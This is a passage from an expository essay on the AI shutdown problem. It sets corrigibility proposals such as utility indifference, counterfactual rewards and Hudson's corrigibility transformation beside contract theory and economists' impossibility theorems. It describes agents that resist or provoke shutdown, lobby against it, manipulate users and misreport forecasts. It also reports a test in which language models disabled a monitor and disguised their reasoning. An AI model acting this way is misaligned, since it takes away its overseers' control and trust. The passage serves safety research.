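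The remedy is to make the two prospects equal after each result. The agent should get 10 if a press comes after heads and 0 if a press comes after tails. With the arm, it then gets 10 on heads and 0 on tails, an average of 5, the same as it gets by watching. An arm that presses on heads is also worth 5, so the agent has no reason to build or dismantle either arm. The value of the long shot returns to its true level of 0.01.

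To calculate these payments, the programmers need a counterfactual. After a press on tails, that is what the agent would have had if the coin had still landed tails but the button had not been pressed. The formula in *Corrigibility* instead uses a conditional expectation, which averages over the cases where the button is not pressed. With the arm in place, all of those cases are heads. Averaging only over tails doesn't work either, because if the arm never fails, tails never occurs without a press and there are no cases to average. A counterfactual calculation keeps the coin on tails, changes only whether the button is pressed, and gives 0. Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might solve the problem and left the details to later work.

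If the arm jams once in a hundred tosses, restricting the average to tails does work, because the agent gets 0 when it jams. The unrestricted formula still gives about 9.90. Basing the payment on the right circumstances therefore solves a good deal of the problem. In general, the payment has to reflect everything that the agent can make a press depend on. If the agent can read a share price that the formula ignores, it can build an arm that responds to that price. The formula can still average over future chance events, provided that nothing can link the press to them. This requirement is hard to meet when the agent knows more than the programmers do, and meeting it would not change shutdown neglect.

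### Making rewards depend on events the agent cannot rig

Armstrong and O'Rourke consider the events on which a reward depends. They call an event riggable if the agent's choice of policy can change its probability, and unriggable otherwise. Their robot at the concert venue can rig "this person has a wristband" because it hands out the wristbands, but it can't rig "this person is over 18".

The policy counterfactual replaces a riggable event with an unriggable one. The designers choose a default policy and ask what would have happened if the robot had always followed it. At the venue, the default is to check everybody's identity card. The robot then earns 1 for serving anyone who *would* have had a wristband under that default and loses 1 for serving anyone who would not. Card checks are always right, so the reward depends on people's ages. The robot can no longer earn reward by giving a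 teenager a wristband and then serving them, so it gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are old enough. The default need not be a good policy. Checking every card annoys the customers and would score −1 per attendee under the original reward.

With a shutdown button, this method would make the agent ignore too many presses. The agent would obey a press only if the programmers would also have pressed the button under the default policy, for example if the agent had stayed idle. It would ignore a press that it provoked by doing something alarming, which is the kind the programmers care about most. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that the method doesn't suit people who want to control the agent in the actual world.

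They offer a second method, the causal counterfactual, for that purpose. It uses two unriggable events as stand-ins for the riggable event and its opposite. At the venue, the robot earns 1 for serving someone the human staff have checked and found old enough, loses 1 for serving someone they have checked and found too young, and gets nothing for serving anyone else. The staff check 1% of people at random, and the robot seldom knows which ones, so it treats everybody's age as though it mattered.

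For a button, the stand-in for a press would carry the shutdown reward, and the stand-in for no press would carry the normal reward. Once the button has been pressed, the stand-in for no press is impossible, so only the shutdown reward counts and the programmers keep real control. But each stand-in can be no more probable than the event it represents would be if the agent did all it could to prevent that event. If the agent can jam the button for certain, the stand-in for a press must have probability zero, and the agent has no reward left to pursue after a press. The method therefore works only if some chance of a press is outside the agent's control, as the random checks are at the venue.

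### Fixed odds are not enough

An event can be unriggable and still leave the agent room to manipulate. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows this for agents that learn their goal while pursuing it. In its running example, a child asks a parent which career to aim for and adopts whichever goal the first parent asked recommends. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1, because banking is easier.

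Suppose a child learns its goal by asking one of its parents. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose its goal by choosing which parent to ask, so the process is riggable. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the child has an even chance of each goal whichever parent it asks, so the process is unriggable. If the parents always agree, the answer reflects a fact about the world that the child can discover but not change. Armstrong and colleagues call this last kind of process uninfluenceable.

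A chess example shows why the stronger condition matters. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent is normally rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded for a black win when it plays white and for a white win when it plays black. Each reward still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent still makes the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

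The same is true of the shutdown button. Even if the probability of a press is exactly one half and the agent cannot change it, the agent may be able to arrange for the button to be pressed only after tails. This would raise v_N from 5 to 10. Armstrong's quantum trigger therefore gives only partial protection.

Armstrong and colleagues also built a small grid world in which an agent could walk to either parent, to some money or to a stethoscope, losing 0.1 reward per step. They compared an ordinary agent with one whose correct goal was defined as whatever the mother would say if asked. The table gives both agents' scores, measured against the mother's answer.

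| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent learns to do | Its score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visit the mother to hear an answer it can already predict, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Avoid both parents and take the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Ask the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

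In the second row, the agent can predict the answer but declines to hear it, because the banker goal keeps half the weight in its reward until someone tells it otherwise. A riggable process can also lead the agent to waste reward. If asking the mother in the first row's world reduced the reward by 1 under either goal, the child in the original example would still ask her, since 10 − 1 is more than the 1 it could get as a doctor.

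The counterfactual remedy works for any learning process. In one example, the designers tell an agent to pursue the goal that they will write down and put in an envelope in an hour's time. The agent can write the note itself, but forging it is useless if the agent must instead pursue the goal that *would* have been in the envelope had the designers never switched it on. However, Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. A shutdown button is a way of modifying a running agent, which is a reason to leave the button in the actual world and use the counterfactual only to calculate the payment, as in the corrected coin example.

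### What economists had already

Economists were already familiar with payments that depend on events people cannot influence. Some crop insurance pays out when rainfall at a weather station is low, whatever happens to the farmer's harvest, so a farmer cannot increase the payout by neglecting the field. But a farmer whose crop fails in a wet year gets no payment. The policy counterfactual has a similar weakness because it can leave out what actually happened.

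The right measure of a result often depends on a counterfactual. The benefit of job training, for example, is what trainees earn minus what they would have earned without it, and economists estimate the second figure by following a control group. Courty and Marschke explain that the Department of Labor did not base its awards on this difference because it was too slow and expensive to measure. An experiment at 16 of the roughly 620 centres took seven years and, by one estimate, cost over $21 million. The Department instead adjusted each centre's target for local unemployment and the kind of trainees it served.

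Economists already had the main ideas and had learned that counterfactuals are hard to use in a contract. The distinction between unriggable and uninfluenceable processes seems more original. Economists needed it less because they usually take people's goals as given and do not ask whether someone could profit by choosing which goal to acquire.

### Who works out the payment

An AI could perhaps calculate counterfactuals with fewer resources than a seven-year experiment requires. In *Corrigibility*, the expectations in the formula are the agent's own and form part of its utility function, so it has nobody to deceive. In a real system, some component would have to produce a number, and if that number is the agent's own report, the agent has the same reason to exaggerate as Milgrom's employee.

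The usual way to get honest forecasts is to reward accuracy with a scoring rule that makes honesty the best choice. The logarithmic rule, for instance, gives a score equal to the logarithm of the probability the forecaster assigned to what happened. Such rules work well for weather because forecasts don't affect it. Programmers, however, would use the forecasts to decide whether to press the shutdown button, and would then observe only the outcome of the choice they made.

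In a 2010 example by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, a principal wants a certain outcome, which follows action A half the time and action B a quarter of the time. An honest forecaster leads the principal to choose A and expects a logarithmic score of −0.69. If the forecaster claims that A succeeds only 20% of the time, the principal chooses B. The outcome of B is easier to predict, so the forecaster's expected score rises to −0.56. Othman and Sandholm proved that, with a single forecaster, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can both reward honesty and let the principal always take the best action.

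A shutdown decision is an extreme case because a machine that is off is very predictable. Suppose leaving the AI running would go well with probability 0.8. A forecaster that reports this honestly expects a score of −0.50 if the programmers leave the AI on. If it falsely predicts disaster, the programmers shut the AI down, and its forecast of what happens after shutdown earns a perfect score of 0. A forecaster with no interest in the AI's survival would thus have a reason to get the AI shut down.

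*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) reviews two earlier ways around the theorem. The principal can choose at random among all the actions, so that any forecast might be tested, but must then sometimes take an action that looks terrible. Alternatively, the expert can choose the action and receive a share of the resulting utility, but this requires the principal to write down a utility function, which programmers do not trust themselves to do.

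Hudson proposes using at least two forecasters and paying each one its accuracy score minus the average score of the others, so the payments sum to zero. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the principal towards a predictable action, because doing so raises its rivals' scores as much as its own. The principal considers the most favourable forecast for each action and takes the action that looks best.

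In the example, suppose one forecaster claims 20% for action A while the other gives the honest forecast of 50%. The principal relies on the 50% and chooses A. The liar's expected logarithmic score is −0.92 and the honest forecaster's is −0.69, so the liar expects to lose 0.22 to its rival. If both claim 20%, the principal chooses B and both get zero. This shared lie is unstable because either forecaster could expect to gain 0.22 by telling the truth about A. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the principal takes the best action and the forecasts for it are honest. A further theorem shows that only zero-sum scoring rules can achieve this under the same symmetry conditions, so developers should not expect the right incentives to arise without deliberate design.

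Hudson tested the scheme on small models that forecast the results of eight possible actions. Models trained in the ordinary way learned to steer the choice. Their forecasts across all actions became less accurate, and the principal's utility stopped improving. With zero-sum training, both accuracy and utility kept rising. Zero-sum training also removed manipulation that a model had already learned.

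Unlike writers on utility indifference, Hudson acknowledges the earlier research that the work draws on. Hudson writes of principals and agents, names Othman and Sandholm's article as the main paper the work responds to, and builds on scoring rules that date back to the *Monthly Weather Review* in 1950. The result is new, but it answers a question that researchers in the earlier field had posed.

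The scheme would help programmers decide whether to press the button more than it would help them set the payment. The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities and that each cares only about its score, which rules out the AI whose compensation is at issue. The larger difficulty is that the payment after a press depends on what would have happened without one, and the scheme gives forecasters only a weak reason to be honest about the action not taken. A rival can exploit a wildly wrong forecast, but a moderately wrong one carries no penalty. Hudson can give forecasters a strict incentive to be honest about any action that the principal takes with some positive probability. To use this for the payment, the programmers would occasionally have to leave the AI running when they would rather stop it, and they would not do so when they thought it was dangerous.

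## What an indifferent agent does when nothing is at stake for it

If the programmers calculate the compensation exactly, a press and no press are worth the same to the agent, so it has no reason either to tamper with the button or to leave it alone. In the running example, provided that tampering itself does not reduce its utility, the agent expects a utility of 100 whether it waits, jams the button or presses the button itself, so an agent that maximises expected utility may do any of the three.

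### Why economists seldom worry about ties

In economics, an agent is indifferent between two actions when the incentive constraint between them binds. Myerson's manager, paid 70 for success, expects 10 from diligence and 10 from abuse, and the usual analysis assumes diligence. It follows the rule that an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers, which *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) calls "canonical". According to *Ambiguous Contracts* (2023), the best incentive-compatible contract inevitably leaves the agent indifferent, because some incentive constraint binds.

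The rule is partly a mathematical convenience. If an indifferent manager chose abuse, the investors would have to pay more than 70. There is no smallest number above 70, so they could always do better with a slightly lower offer, and no best contract would exist. *Designing Exploration Contracts* (2024) gives this reason for the rule, that it makes the principal's problem well defined.

The rule also seems harmless, because a tiny payment would make the manager prefer diligence. At a wage of 70.02, diligence is worth 10.01 to the manager and abuse 10.005, and the investors pay only 0.01 more on average. Incentive compatibility is weak if the intended action does at least as well as every alternative, and strict if it does better than all of them. Here an extra 0.02 in wages makes it strict. *Game-Theoretic Malware Detection* (2020) similarly argues that when a leader commits to a strategy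 and a follower responds, an arbitrarily small change by the leader can always make the follower strictly prefer one of its best responses.

*Pure or Unstable* (2026) restates a theorem by Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir, which says that in "generic" games the leader can do equally well whether the follower breaks ties for or against the leader. Games whose payoffs happen to line up exactly can be exceptions.

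The payment must also be larger if the agent ignores tiny differences. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (2023) studies followers who may choose any response within some margin of their best one. In one of its examples, with numbers filled in, a follower gets 10 from either of two responses, while the leader gets 10 from one and 9.5 from the other. If the follower's margin is 1, the leader must give up 1 on average to rule out the worse response, so it does better to accept 9.5. A trained AI may well be more like this follower than like a perfect maximiser.

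With several agents, even strict incentives may not guarantee the intended behaviour. Suppose two workers can each work on a project at a cost of 1. The project always succeeds if both work, succeeds 30% of the time if one works, and never succeeds if neither does. Each worker gets a bonus of 1.5 if it succeeds. If both work, each gains 0.5, whereas a worker who slacked off would expect only 0.45, so working is strictly better. But if neither works, a worker who started alone would expect 0.3 × 1.5 − 1 = −0.55. Both working and neither working are therefore equilibria, since no worker gains by changing their behaviour alone.

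Implementation theory, which Eric Maskin founded in the 1970s, looks for mechanisms in which every equilibrium is good. In this example, the employer can raise one worker's bonus to 3.4. That worker then makes an effort whatever the other does, and the other also makes an effort for a bonus of 1.5. This costs an extra 1.9, which is no longer a tiny payment. *Multi-Agent Contract Design* (2023) calls the favourable tie-breaking rule unreasonable in its multi-agent setting. *Black-Box Lifting and Robustness Theorems for Multi-Agent Contracts* (2025) proves guarantees for the principal across a very broad class of equilibria. Its proofs drop some agents from the contract and raise the others' shares, in one case doubling them.

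A single AI with a single button has no other agent to coordinate with, so its unwanted equilibria are the tied actions. Programmers who run several AIs could face both ties and coordination problems.

### A bonus for the press rewards causing one

The economists' remedy would be to add a small payment, ε, that settles the tie. If the agent receives it after a press, its expected utility becomes

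(1 − p) × v_N + p × (v_N + ε) = v_N + pε.

If ε is positive, however small, the agent now gains by causing a press, as it did when f was set too high. If ε is negative, the agent blocks the press.

The manager had a tie between a good action and a bad one, so a raise that favoured the good one was enough. In the shutdown problem, the good behaviour is to leave p, the probability of a press, where it is, and the bad ones are to push it down or up. Any reward that depends only on whether a press occurs makes the agent's utility linear in p, so utility is highest at p = 0, highest at p = 1, or the same everywhere. No such reward can make the agent strictly prefer to leave p at a value in between.

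The payment creates a strict preference only if it depends on whether the agent tampers. Programmers could pay the agent 0.01 for not tampering, but they would have to recognise tampering, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's work on incomplete contracts suggests that they could not list every form of it in advance. They may not need the payment if tampering already uses up something the agent values.

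### How large an error a tampering cost can absorb

Let c be the utility the agent loses by tampering and d the amount by which tampering shifts the probability of a press. If a press and no press differ in value by a gap g, tampering gains the agent at most g × d. The agent therefore has no reason to tamper as long as

g ≤ c/d.

With c = 1 and d = 0.5, a gap of up to 2 is harmless in either direction. The same rule gives the range of 80 to 105 found earlier for a tampering cost of 4, because jamming the button shifts p by 0.2 and guaranteeing a press shifts it by 0.8.

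When the compensation is exact, g is zero and the agent loses c by tampering. It is still indifferent to whether the button is pressed, but it strictly prefers to leave the button alone. For a perfect maximiser, a c of one millionth would be enough. The economists' confidence about ties therefore carries over to shutdown if tampering always loses the agent at least a little utility.

An indifferent agent will still tamper with the button if tampering has a side benefit. Suppose that blocking the button gives the agent 1 unit of utility and lowers the probability of a press by 0.5. The agent will block it even though the compensation for a press is exact. The programmers could cancel this benefit by making a press worth 2 units more than no press, but the agent would then gain by causing a press whenever it could do so without giving up too much utility elsewhere.

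### Small side effects

In Carey's model, whether a shutdown order protects the human depends on such a side effect. A human directs an AI that can take a safe action, worth 1, or a risky one. The AI's reward function has a sign error 10% of the time, and the risky action is very harmful half the time. A faulty AI takes the risky action even when it is harmful, so the human loses 50 in 5% of cases. This lowers the average by 2.5, and the human can gain at most 2. If the AI always obeys a shutdown order, the human can ask for the safe action and then order a shutdown. The human then gets 1 from a sound AI and 0 from a faulty one, which is shut down before it does harm, for an average of 0.9.

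Carey then adds a detour around the point where the human can stop the AI. A large reward for shutting down makes the detour unappealing, but it also makes a sound AI shut down, so the human gets nothing. Compensation equal to what the AI expects from continuing works better if the detour is slightly worse for the AI than the ordinary route. The AI then stays on the ordinary route, and the human again expects 0.9. If the detour is slightly better for the AI, a faulty AI takes it, and no instructions can give the human a positive expected value. Carey thinks this case is just as realistic as the other, because the AI might find another use for the resources that make up the button.

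The compensation could instead track the value of avoiding shutdown, including any benefit from the detour. But Carey objects that exact indifference leaves the AI's choice undefined. The human could break ties, but this AI is indifferent between shutting down and its best alternative whenever shutdown is available, so it would defer to the human at every such point. That would defeat the purpose of giving it any autonomy, and Carey leaves the problem unsolved.

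Koen Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* shows the same sensitivity in a simulated car factory. The agent earns 2 for each petrol car until people press a button to end petrol production. After that, it earns the most by building electric cars, at 1 each. In each step it can build ten cars, or build nine and lobby for an earlier or later press. Without compensation, it lobbies for a later press. Raising the reward for electric cars after the press to exactly 2 stops the lobbying, but at 1.5 the agent still lobbies for a later press, and at 2.5 it lobbies for an earlier one.

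A compensation term that the agent calculates for itself removed the lobbying at all five levels of lobbying power in the comparison. Lobbying costs a car, so the tie breaks in the right direction. Holtman then let the agent press or disable the button directly, with a side effect on that step's production:

| Production while tampering | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 99% of normal | Leaves the button alone |
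| 100% of normal | Is indifferent between leaving it alone, pressing it and disabling it |
| 101% of normal | Presses it or disables it |

A difference of a tenth of a car in either direction is enough to decide what the agent does. Holtman advises designing the button so that tampering with it takes substantial physical resources, and above all so that disabling it does, since silent disabling is usually the more dangerous outcome. In one suggested design, the agent may pursue its normal goal only while it keeps receiving signed permission messages from a remote centre. People press the button by stopping the messages, and to fake them, an agent would have to break the encryption or attack the centre.

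Ties also arise when the agent builds other machines. If a second assembly line costs the same with or without a stop function, the compensated agent doesn't care which it builds. Holtman breaks this tie by adding a large penalty if the agent lets its expected reward after a button press fall below a minimum. Reducing the compensation to 90% also works, but it brings back a weak incentive to lobby. None of the agents in this test would insist on a stop function for a machine that makes only petrol engines, because the shutdown reward counts only finished cars.

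Holtman's proof that the agent is corrigible uses a tie-breaking rule much like the economists'. Among equally good actions, the agent must choose one that leaves its reward function unchanged, if there is one. Economists defend their rule by noting that a small payment would have the same effect. Programmers can write a tie-breaking rule directly into an agent they design from scratch, but they have no obvious way to instill one through training.

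### When indifference is enough

An agent can also affect whether the shutdown button is pressed by influencing the person who decides. *Human Control* therefore sets a standard for both the AI and the human, called "shutdown instructability". The AI must shut down if told to. The human must be vigilant, which means asking for shutdown whenever the available information makes it the better option. Shutting the AI down must also leave the human no worse off, on average, than a neutral baseline. Carey and Everitt prove that an AI that meets this standard benefits the human.

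A weak version of the standard only requires the AI to obey instructions that the human actually gives. The full version also covers instructions that the human would never give, perhaps because the AI has ensured that the human won't give them.

Proposition 16 shows that utility indifference achieves the weak version under the four conditions mentioned earlier, and its proof relies heavily on them. The compensated agent chooses a first action that is best for its normal goal, given that no shutdown instruction arrives. Two of the conditions ensure that every such action leaves the human vigilant and the AI able to obey. A third makes shutdown harmless after any policy. A large enough penalty for staying on after an instruction then makes the AI obey.

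The word "every" matters in these conditions because Carey and Everitt don't assume that the AI will break ties in the human's favor. Every tied action must therefore be acceptable. In this respect, their conditions are closer to implementation theory than to the canonical rule.

Their counterexample has an AI that can manipulate its user before the user decides whether to ask for shutdown. The user wants shutdown half the time and, unless the AI has interfered, asks for it exactly then. Manipulation adds a bonus to the AI's reward, and any positive bonus is enough to make the compensated AI manipulate the user. The AI then obeys every instruction it receives. The user's expected utility is −1/4, compared with 0 if the AI had shut down. The AI manipulates for the bonus, just as Holtman's agent tampers for a tenth of a car. It gains nothing from preventing the shutdown instruction itself.

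Carey and Everitt also test "causal indifference", which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. The AI imagines one world where somebody sets the instruction to "continue" and another where somebody sets it to "shut down", and maximises a fixed weighting of its rewards in the two. This is the closest published proposal to the two-branch correction described earlier. The AI prepares for shutdown, because the shutdown world always counts, and it avoids building subagents that won't stop. It can also meet the full standard, under a weaker condition on its ability to obey. But it fails the manipulation example in the same way, because fixed weights don't offset a bonus for manipulation.

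### Paying the agent to accept

Hudson's corrigibility transformation, in the version revised in August 2026, moves the tie-breaking payment from the press to a choice that the developers can observe. Hudson writes about "updates", which can be any change to the agent's goal, including shutdown. The construction has four steps:

1. Make the agent short-sighted, so that it cares only about an immediate reward for each action. Set that reward to the long-run value that the original goal would predict for the action.
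2. Let the agent refuse updates at no cost. Each action now comes in two versions, one that refuses any update and one that accepts it.
3. Reward both versions with the predicted value of refusing, so that the agent no longer minds which it chooses.
4. Add a small bonus, δ, to every version that accepts.

The first step alone would change nothing, because an action that protects the agent's goal would still have a high predicted value. The second step makes other kinds of resistance pointless, even though it looks like the opposite of what developers want, because an agent that can refuse freely has no reason to put effort into blocking the signal.

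Hudson illustrates this with an agent that must cross a tile where a shutdown request may arrive, and that can make a detour to disable the request. Suppose that going straight to the target is worth 100 if the agent refuses and 20 if it accepts, and that the detour reduces the value to 95. With δ = 1, the values are as follows:

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse | 100 | 100 |
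| Go straight, accept | 20 | 101 |
| Make the detour, refuse | 95 | 95 |
| Make the detour, accept | 95 | 96 |

The agent now goes straight to the target and accepts a request if one comes.

The agent gets 101 for this choice however likely the request is, because it earns δ by being willing to accept. A bonus for the press has an expected value of pε, which the agent can increase by raising p. The expected payoff from δ doesn't depend on p, so the agent gains nothing by provoking a request. This holds however large δ is, since it adds the same amount to every action that accepts. Applied this way, the economists' remedy doesn't require developers to recognise every kind of tampering, because they built the channel for refusing and can see whether the agent uses it.

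Hudson proves that the transformed agent performs as well as the original until someone requests an update, and that no other corrigible goal does better. The proofs assume that the original goal does not include its own survival and that, apart from updates, an action has the same effects whatever the agent's goal. The method also needs honest predictions of what would happen after a refusal, and Hudson suggests using the zero-sum scoring described earlier to get them.

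The agent can still face a tie. If the detour took no extra time, it would be worth the same as going straight, 100 with refusal and 101 with acceptance, and the bonus couldn't break the tie because it goes to both routes. Hudson acknowledges this in a footnote and recommends designing the update system so that disrupting it lowers the agent's utility at least slightly. Holtman gives the same advice. If the detour had a side benefit of 0.5, the agent would take it, as Carey's agent does.

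An agent can satisfy Hudson's definition of corrigibility and still block an update, though it has no incentive to do so. The definition requires that the agent's set of best actions stay the same when the designers guarantee that its goal will survive any update. An action that blocks updates without lowering the agent's utility can belong to that set with or without the guarantee.

### Tests on gridworlds and language models

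Hudson tested the transformation in two gridworlds, simple simulations in which an agent moves between squares. In one, the agent had to cross two tiles, each with a 90% chance of shutting it down. One tile represented the developers' official channel and the other an unauthorised one. The agent could disable either tile by pushing a button, and most versions could also refuse an official request. The developers wanted it to disable only the unauthorised tile.

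Across 64 training runs, the transformed agent accepted official shutdown 89% of the time when both tiles were active and 92% when only the official one was. Since the signal came about 90% of the time, the agent accepted almost every request. None of the four alternatives reached a 10% acceptance rate. An agent that could not refuse learned to push the button that disabled the official tile, in 63% and 80% of runs. In theory, rewarding shutdown at four times the value of the target should have made the agent step back onto the tile until a request came. Agents trained this way mostly refused, which shows that training doesn't always produce the behaviour a reward makes optimal.

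In the other gridworld, an agent collected fruit, and picking supervised unripe fruit usually triggered an update. The agent that could not refuse updates avoided the supervised fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, a large reward for accepting updates worked about as well as the transformation, although the rewarded agent often passed up an adjacent ripe fruit to look for one that would trigger an update. The rewarded agent accepted updates 74% of the time where fruit was scarce, compared with 95% for the transformed agent.

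The language-model test used coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating. Hudson told three models to cheat and warned them that a monitor would read their reasoning and stop them if it detected cheating. In some runs, the models could switch the monitor off. Hudson changed only the written instructions and did not train the models. Each model received 64 problems per condition. The table shows how often each model disabled the monitor.

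| Model | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 87.5% | 3.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.8% | 0% |
| GLM-5-Turbo | 100% | 0% |
| Average | 73.4% | 1.0% |

The models also tried to disguise their reasoning less often, with the average rate falling from 17.3% to 0.1%. Kimi-K2.5 made nearly all of these attempts. The models still cheated about 90% of the time, as intended, because the transformation is supposed to change how an agent treats updates, not what it pursues.

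This is weaker evidence than the gridworld results because the instructions described the transformed goal in words, including that the model should not actually disable the monitor. Much of the drop may therefore come only from the models following instructions. Hudson expects training on the transformed reward to have a more robust effect, but has so far tried this only on small networks in gridworlds.

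### Ranking the goals instead of balancing them

Another way to avoid ties is to make deference worth more than anything else the agent could gain. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, does this for an assistant in an off-switch game where each side may know things the other doesn't. The assistant can act at once, wait for a human to approve or switch it off, or switch itself off. Its utility is a weighted sum of five terms, in order of priority:

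1. Deference: +1 for waiting and −1 for acting alone or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: a penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if everything it says is true and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: a penalty for changing how achievable a range of other goals are.
5. The task itself, with a utility between −B and B.

The weights must be far enough apart that gains on lower terms can't outweigh a loss on a higher one. If B is 10 and any irreversible step incurs the full impact penalty, weights of 43, 30, 22, 21 and 1 meet Nayebi's conditions. An assistant that acts without permission loses 2 × 43 = 86 on deference. It could gain at most 44 + 21 + 20 = 85 on truthfulness, impact and the task together, so it strictly prefers to wait.

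As in Hudson's scheme, the reward for deference doesn't depend on what the human then decides. But Nayebi's assistant isn't indifferent to that decision. If approval would bring it 10 on the task and being switched off would bring 0, it prefers approval, and only the other terms in its objective keep it from seeking approval by improper means. In economics, these terms would be heavy fines, which leave slack in the incentive constraint but work only for the misconduct they cover. The truthfulness term, for example, depends only on whether each statement is true, so an assistant that keeps quiet about a fault loses nothing on it. In the version published in 2026, Nayebi extends the fines to changes in the assistant's own values and in people's ability to switch it off.

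The proof that this assistant benefits people relies on two assumptions from Carey and Everitt, that the human is vigilant and that switching the assistant off at the start does no harm on average. Nayebi does allow for imperfect training. With the weights above, the probability of a violation is at most about 2.3 times the planning error plus 9.3 times the error in the learned utility. Even with no planning error, an error of 0.01 in the learned utility therefore allows a violation probability of up to about 9.3%.

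Under strict priority, the assistant waits for permission before every action, which is the loss of autonomy that worried Carey. In Garber and colleagues' file-deletion example, always waiting gives both sides a payoff of 1, while the best policy would give them 1.75.

Nayebi extends the guarantee to assistants that act over many rounds and create subagents, but the conditions in the 2025 version are very restrictive. Each safety margin must exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is how much the assistant values the next round relative to the current one, and M is the sum of the first four weights and B times the fifth. The margin for low impact is smaller than the fourth weight, while M is more than four times that weight because it also includes three larger ones. So γ/(1 − γ) must be below 1/8, which means γ must be below 1/9. The theorem therefore covers only assistants that value each round at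 less than a ninth of the one before, which rules out most long projects.

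## Whether the impossibility theorems are the same

Most proposals so far fail at least one of the demands that Soares and colleagues made, so perhaps no design can meet them all. AI researchers have proved several theorems along these lines. These mostly differ from economists' impossibility theorems about voting, trade and teamwork, though anyone who thinks that utility indifference is a rediscovery of economists' ideas might expect them to match. The shutdown theorems are about what a single agent can consistently prefer, while the economists' theorems are about groups and budgets.

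### Four theorems about groups and budgets

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that the only voting rule that never rewards a false ballot is dictatorship, under which one voter's ballot always decides. Their theorem assumes three or more possible winners, voters who may rank the options in any order, and no payments. A single voter is automatically the dictator and has no reason to lie. An AI that decides for itself whether to stop is such a voter. The theorem also allows the programmers to be the dictator, which they would prefer. It does not cover tampering, which changes the ballot that somebody else casts.

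Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) considered a seller and a buyer who each know only their own value for an object. If the ranges of possible values overlap, no scheme can arrange every worthwhile sale while also making honesty in each trader's interest, letting either trader decline, and using no outside money. Myerson's mediator example illustrates the problem with only two possible values for each trader. The mediator has a 1/12 chance of missing a worthwhile sale.

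A subsidy would solve the mediator's problem. Suppose the mediator arranges every worthwhile sale, and an outsider adds 10 to each trader's profit whenever both are eager. An honest eager seller then expects 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 60 = 40. Posing as reluctant also brings 0.5 × 80 = 40, so the seller has no reason to lie, and neither does the buyer. The outsider pays 20 a quarter of the time, or 5 on average. Programmers who compensate an AI in utility can provide such a subsidy without giving anything up.

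Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont studied groups whose members make a joint decision and can pay one another. They proved in the late 1970s that no scheme can always choose the option with the greatest total value, make honesty each member's best policy whatever the others report, and keep all the payments within the group. Suppose one housemate would gain 60 from buying a sofa instead of a table, and the other would lose 50. The standard scheme buys the sofa and charges the first housemate 50, the second one's reported loss. If the second housemate received that money, they would gain by claiming a loss of 59, so it has to go to someone outside the group. But programmers can deduct 50 from an AI's utility without giving it to anyone.

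Holmström (1982) proved a similar result about partners who share everything they produce and cannot observe one another's effort. Suppose two partners' joint output is the sum of their efforts, and an effort of e costs a partner e²/2. The efficient effort is 1 each. Partners who split the output equally choose only 0.5, because each keeps half of what an extra unit of effort produces. Holmström's remedy is to bring in an outsider, so that the partners' total pay no longer has to equal their output. If the outsider takes the output, pays each partner an amount equal to all of it, and charges each a fixed fee of 1, both choose an effort of 1 and the outsider breaks even.

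| Theorem | What no scheme can combine | What the shutdown problem lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gibbard–Satterthwaite | Three or more possible outcomes, no reward for lying, no dictator | Several voters, and a ban on payments |
| Myerson–Satterthwaite | Every worthwhile sale, honesty, voluntary participation, no outside money | Two traders, and a limit on outside money |
| Green–Laffont | The best joint decision, honesty whatever others report, payments that stay in the group | A group, and a budget that must balance |
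| Holmström | Efficient effort by every partner, with the whole output shared among them | Several partners, and a fixed output to divide |

Some of these assumptions could hold in other settings. Programmers who had to compensate an AI with computing time, without knowing how much it requires, would be in much the same position as Myerson and Satterthwaite's buyer. Several AIs working on one task could face Holmström's problem if their rewards had to add up to a fixed total. Neither problem affects a single agent whose utility function the programmers write.

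### Four plans and a circle

The proof in *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, a post on the forum LessWrong, involves neither a group nor a budget. It concerns one agent, a utility function U, and an event to which the agent is supposed to be indifferent, such as a press of the shutdown button. It combines two conditions:

- Sane pure bets: if two actions make a press equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected U.
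- Weak indifference: if one action has a higher expected U than another when a press comes, and also when no press comes, the agent prefers it.

The first condition requires the agent to be competent. The second stops it from giving up utility to influence the button, since an action that is worse whether or not the button is pressed can only appeal to the agent by making the better of the two cases more likely.

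The post illustrates the conflict with a courier who carries bets between two countries at war. The table adapts a reader's translation of this example into shutdown terms and keeps the post's numbers. The agent can alarm people, which makes a button press 90% likely, or reassure them, which makes it 10% likely. It can also bet either that it will keep running or that somebody will stop it. Plans B and D involve extra work that lowers utility by 0.1.

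| Plan | U if no press | U if a press | Chance of a press | Expected U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: alarm people, bet on running | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B: alarm people, bet on a press | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| C: reassure people, bet on a press | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| D: reassure people, bet on running | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

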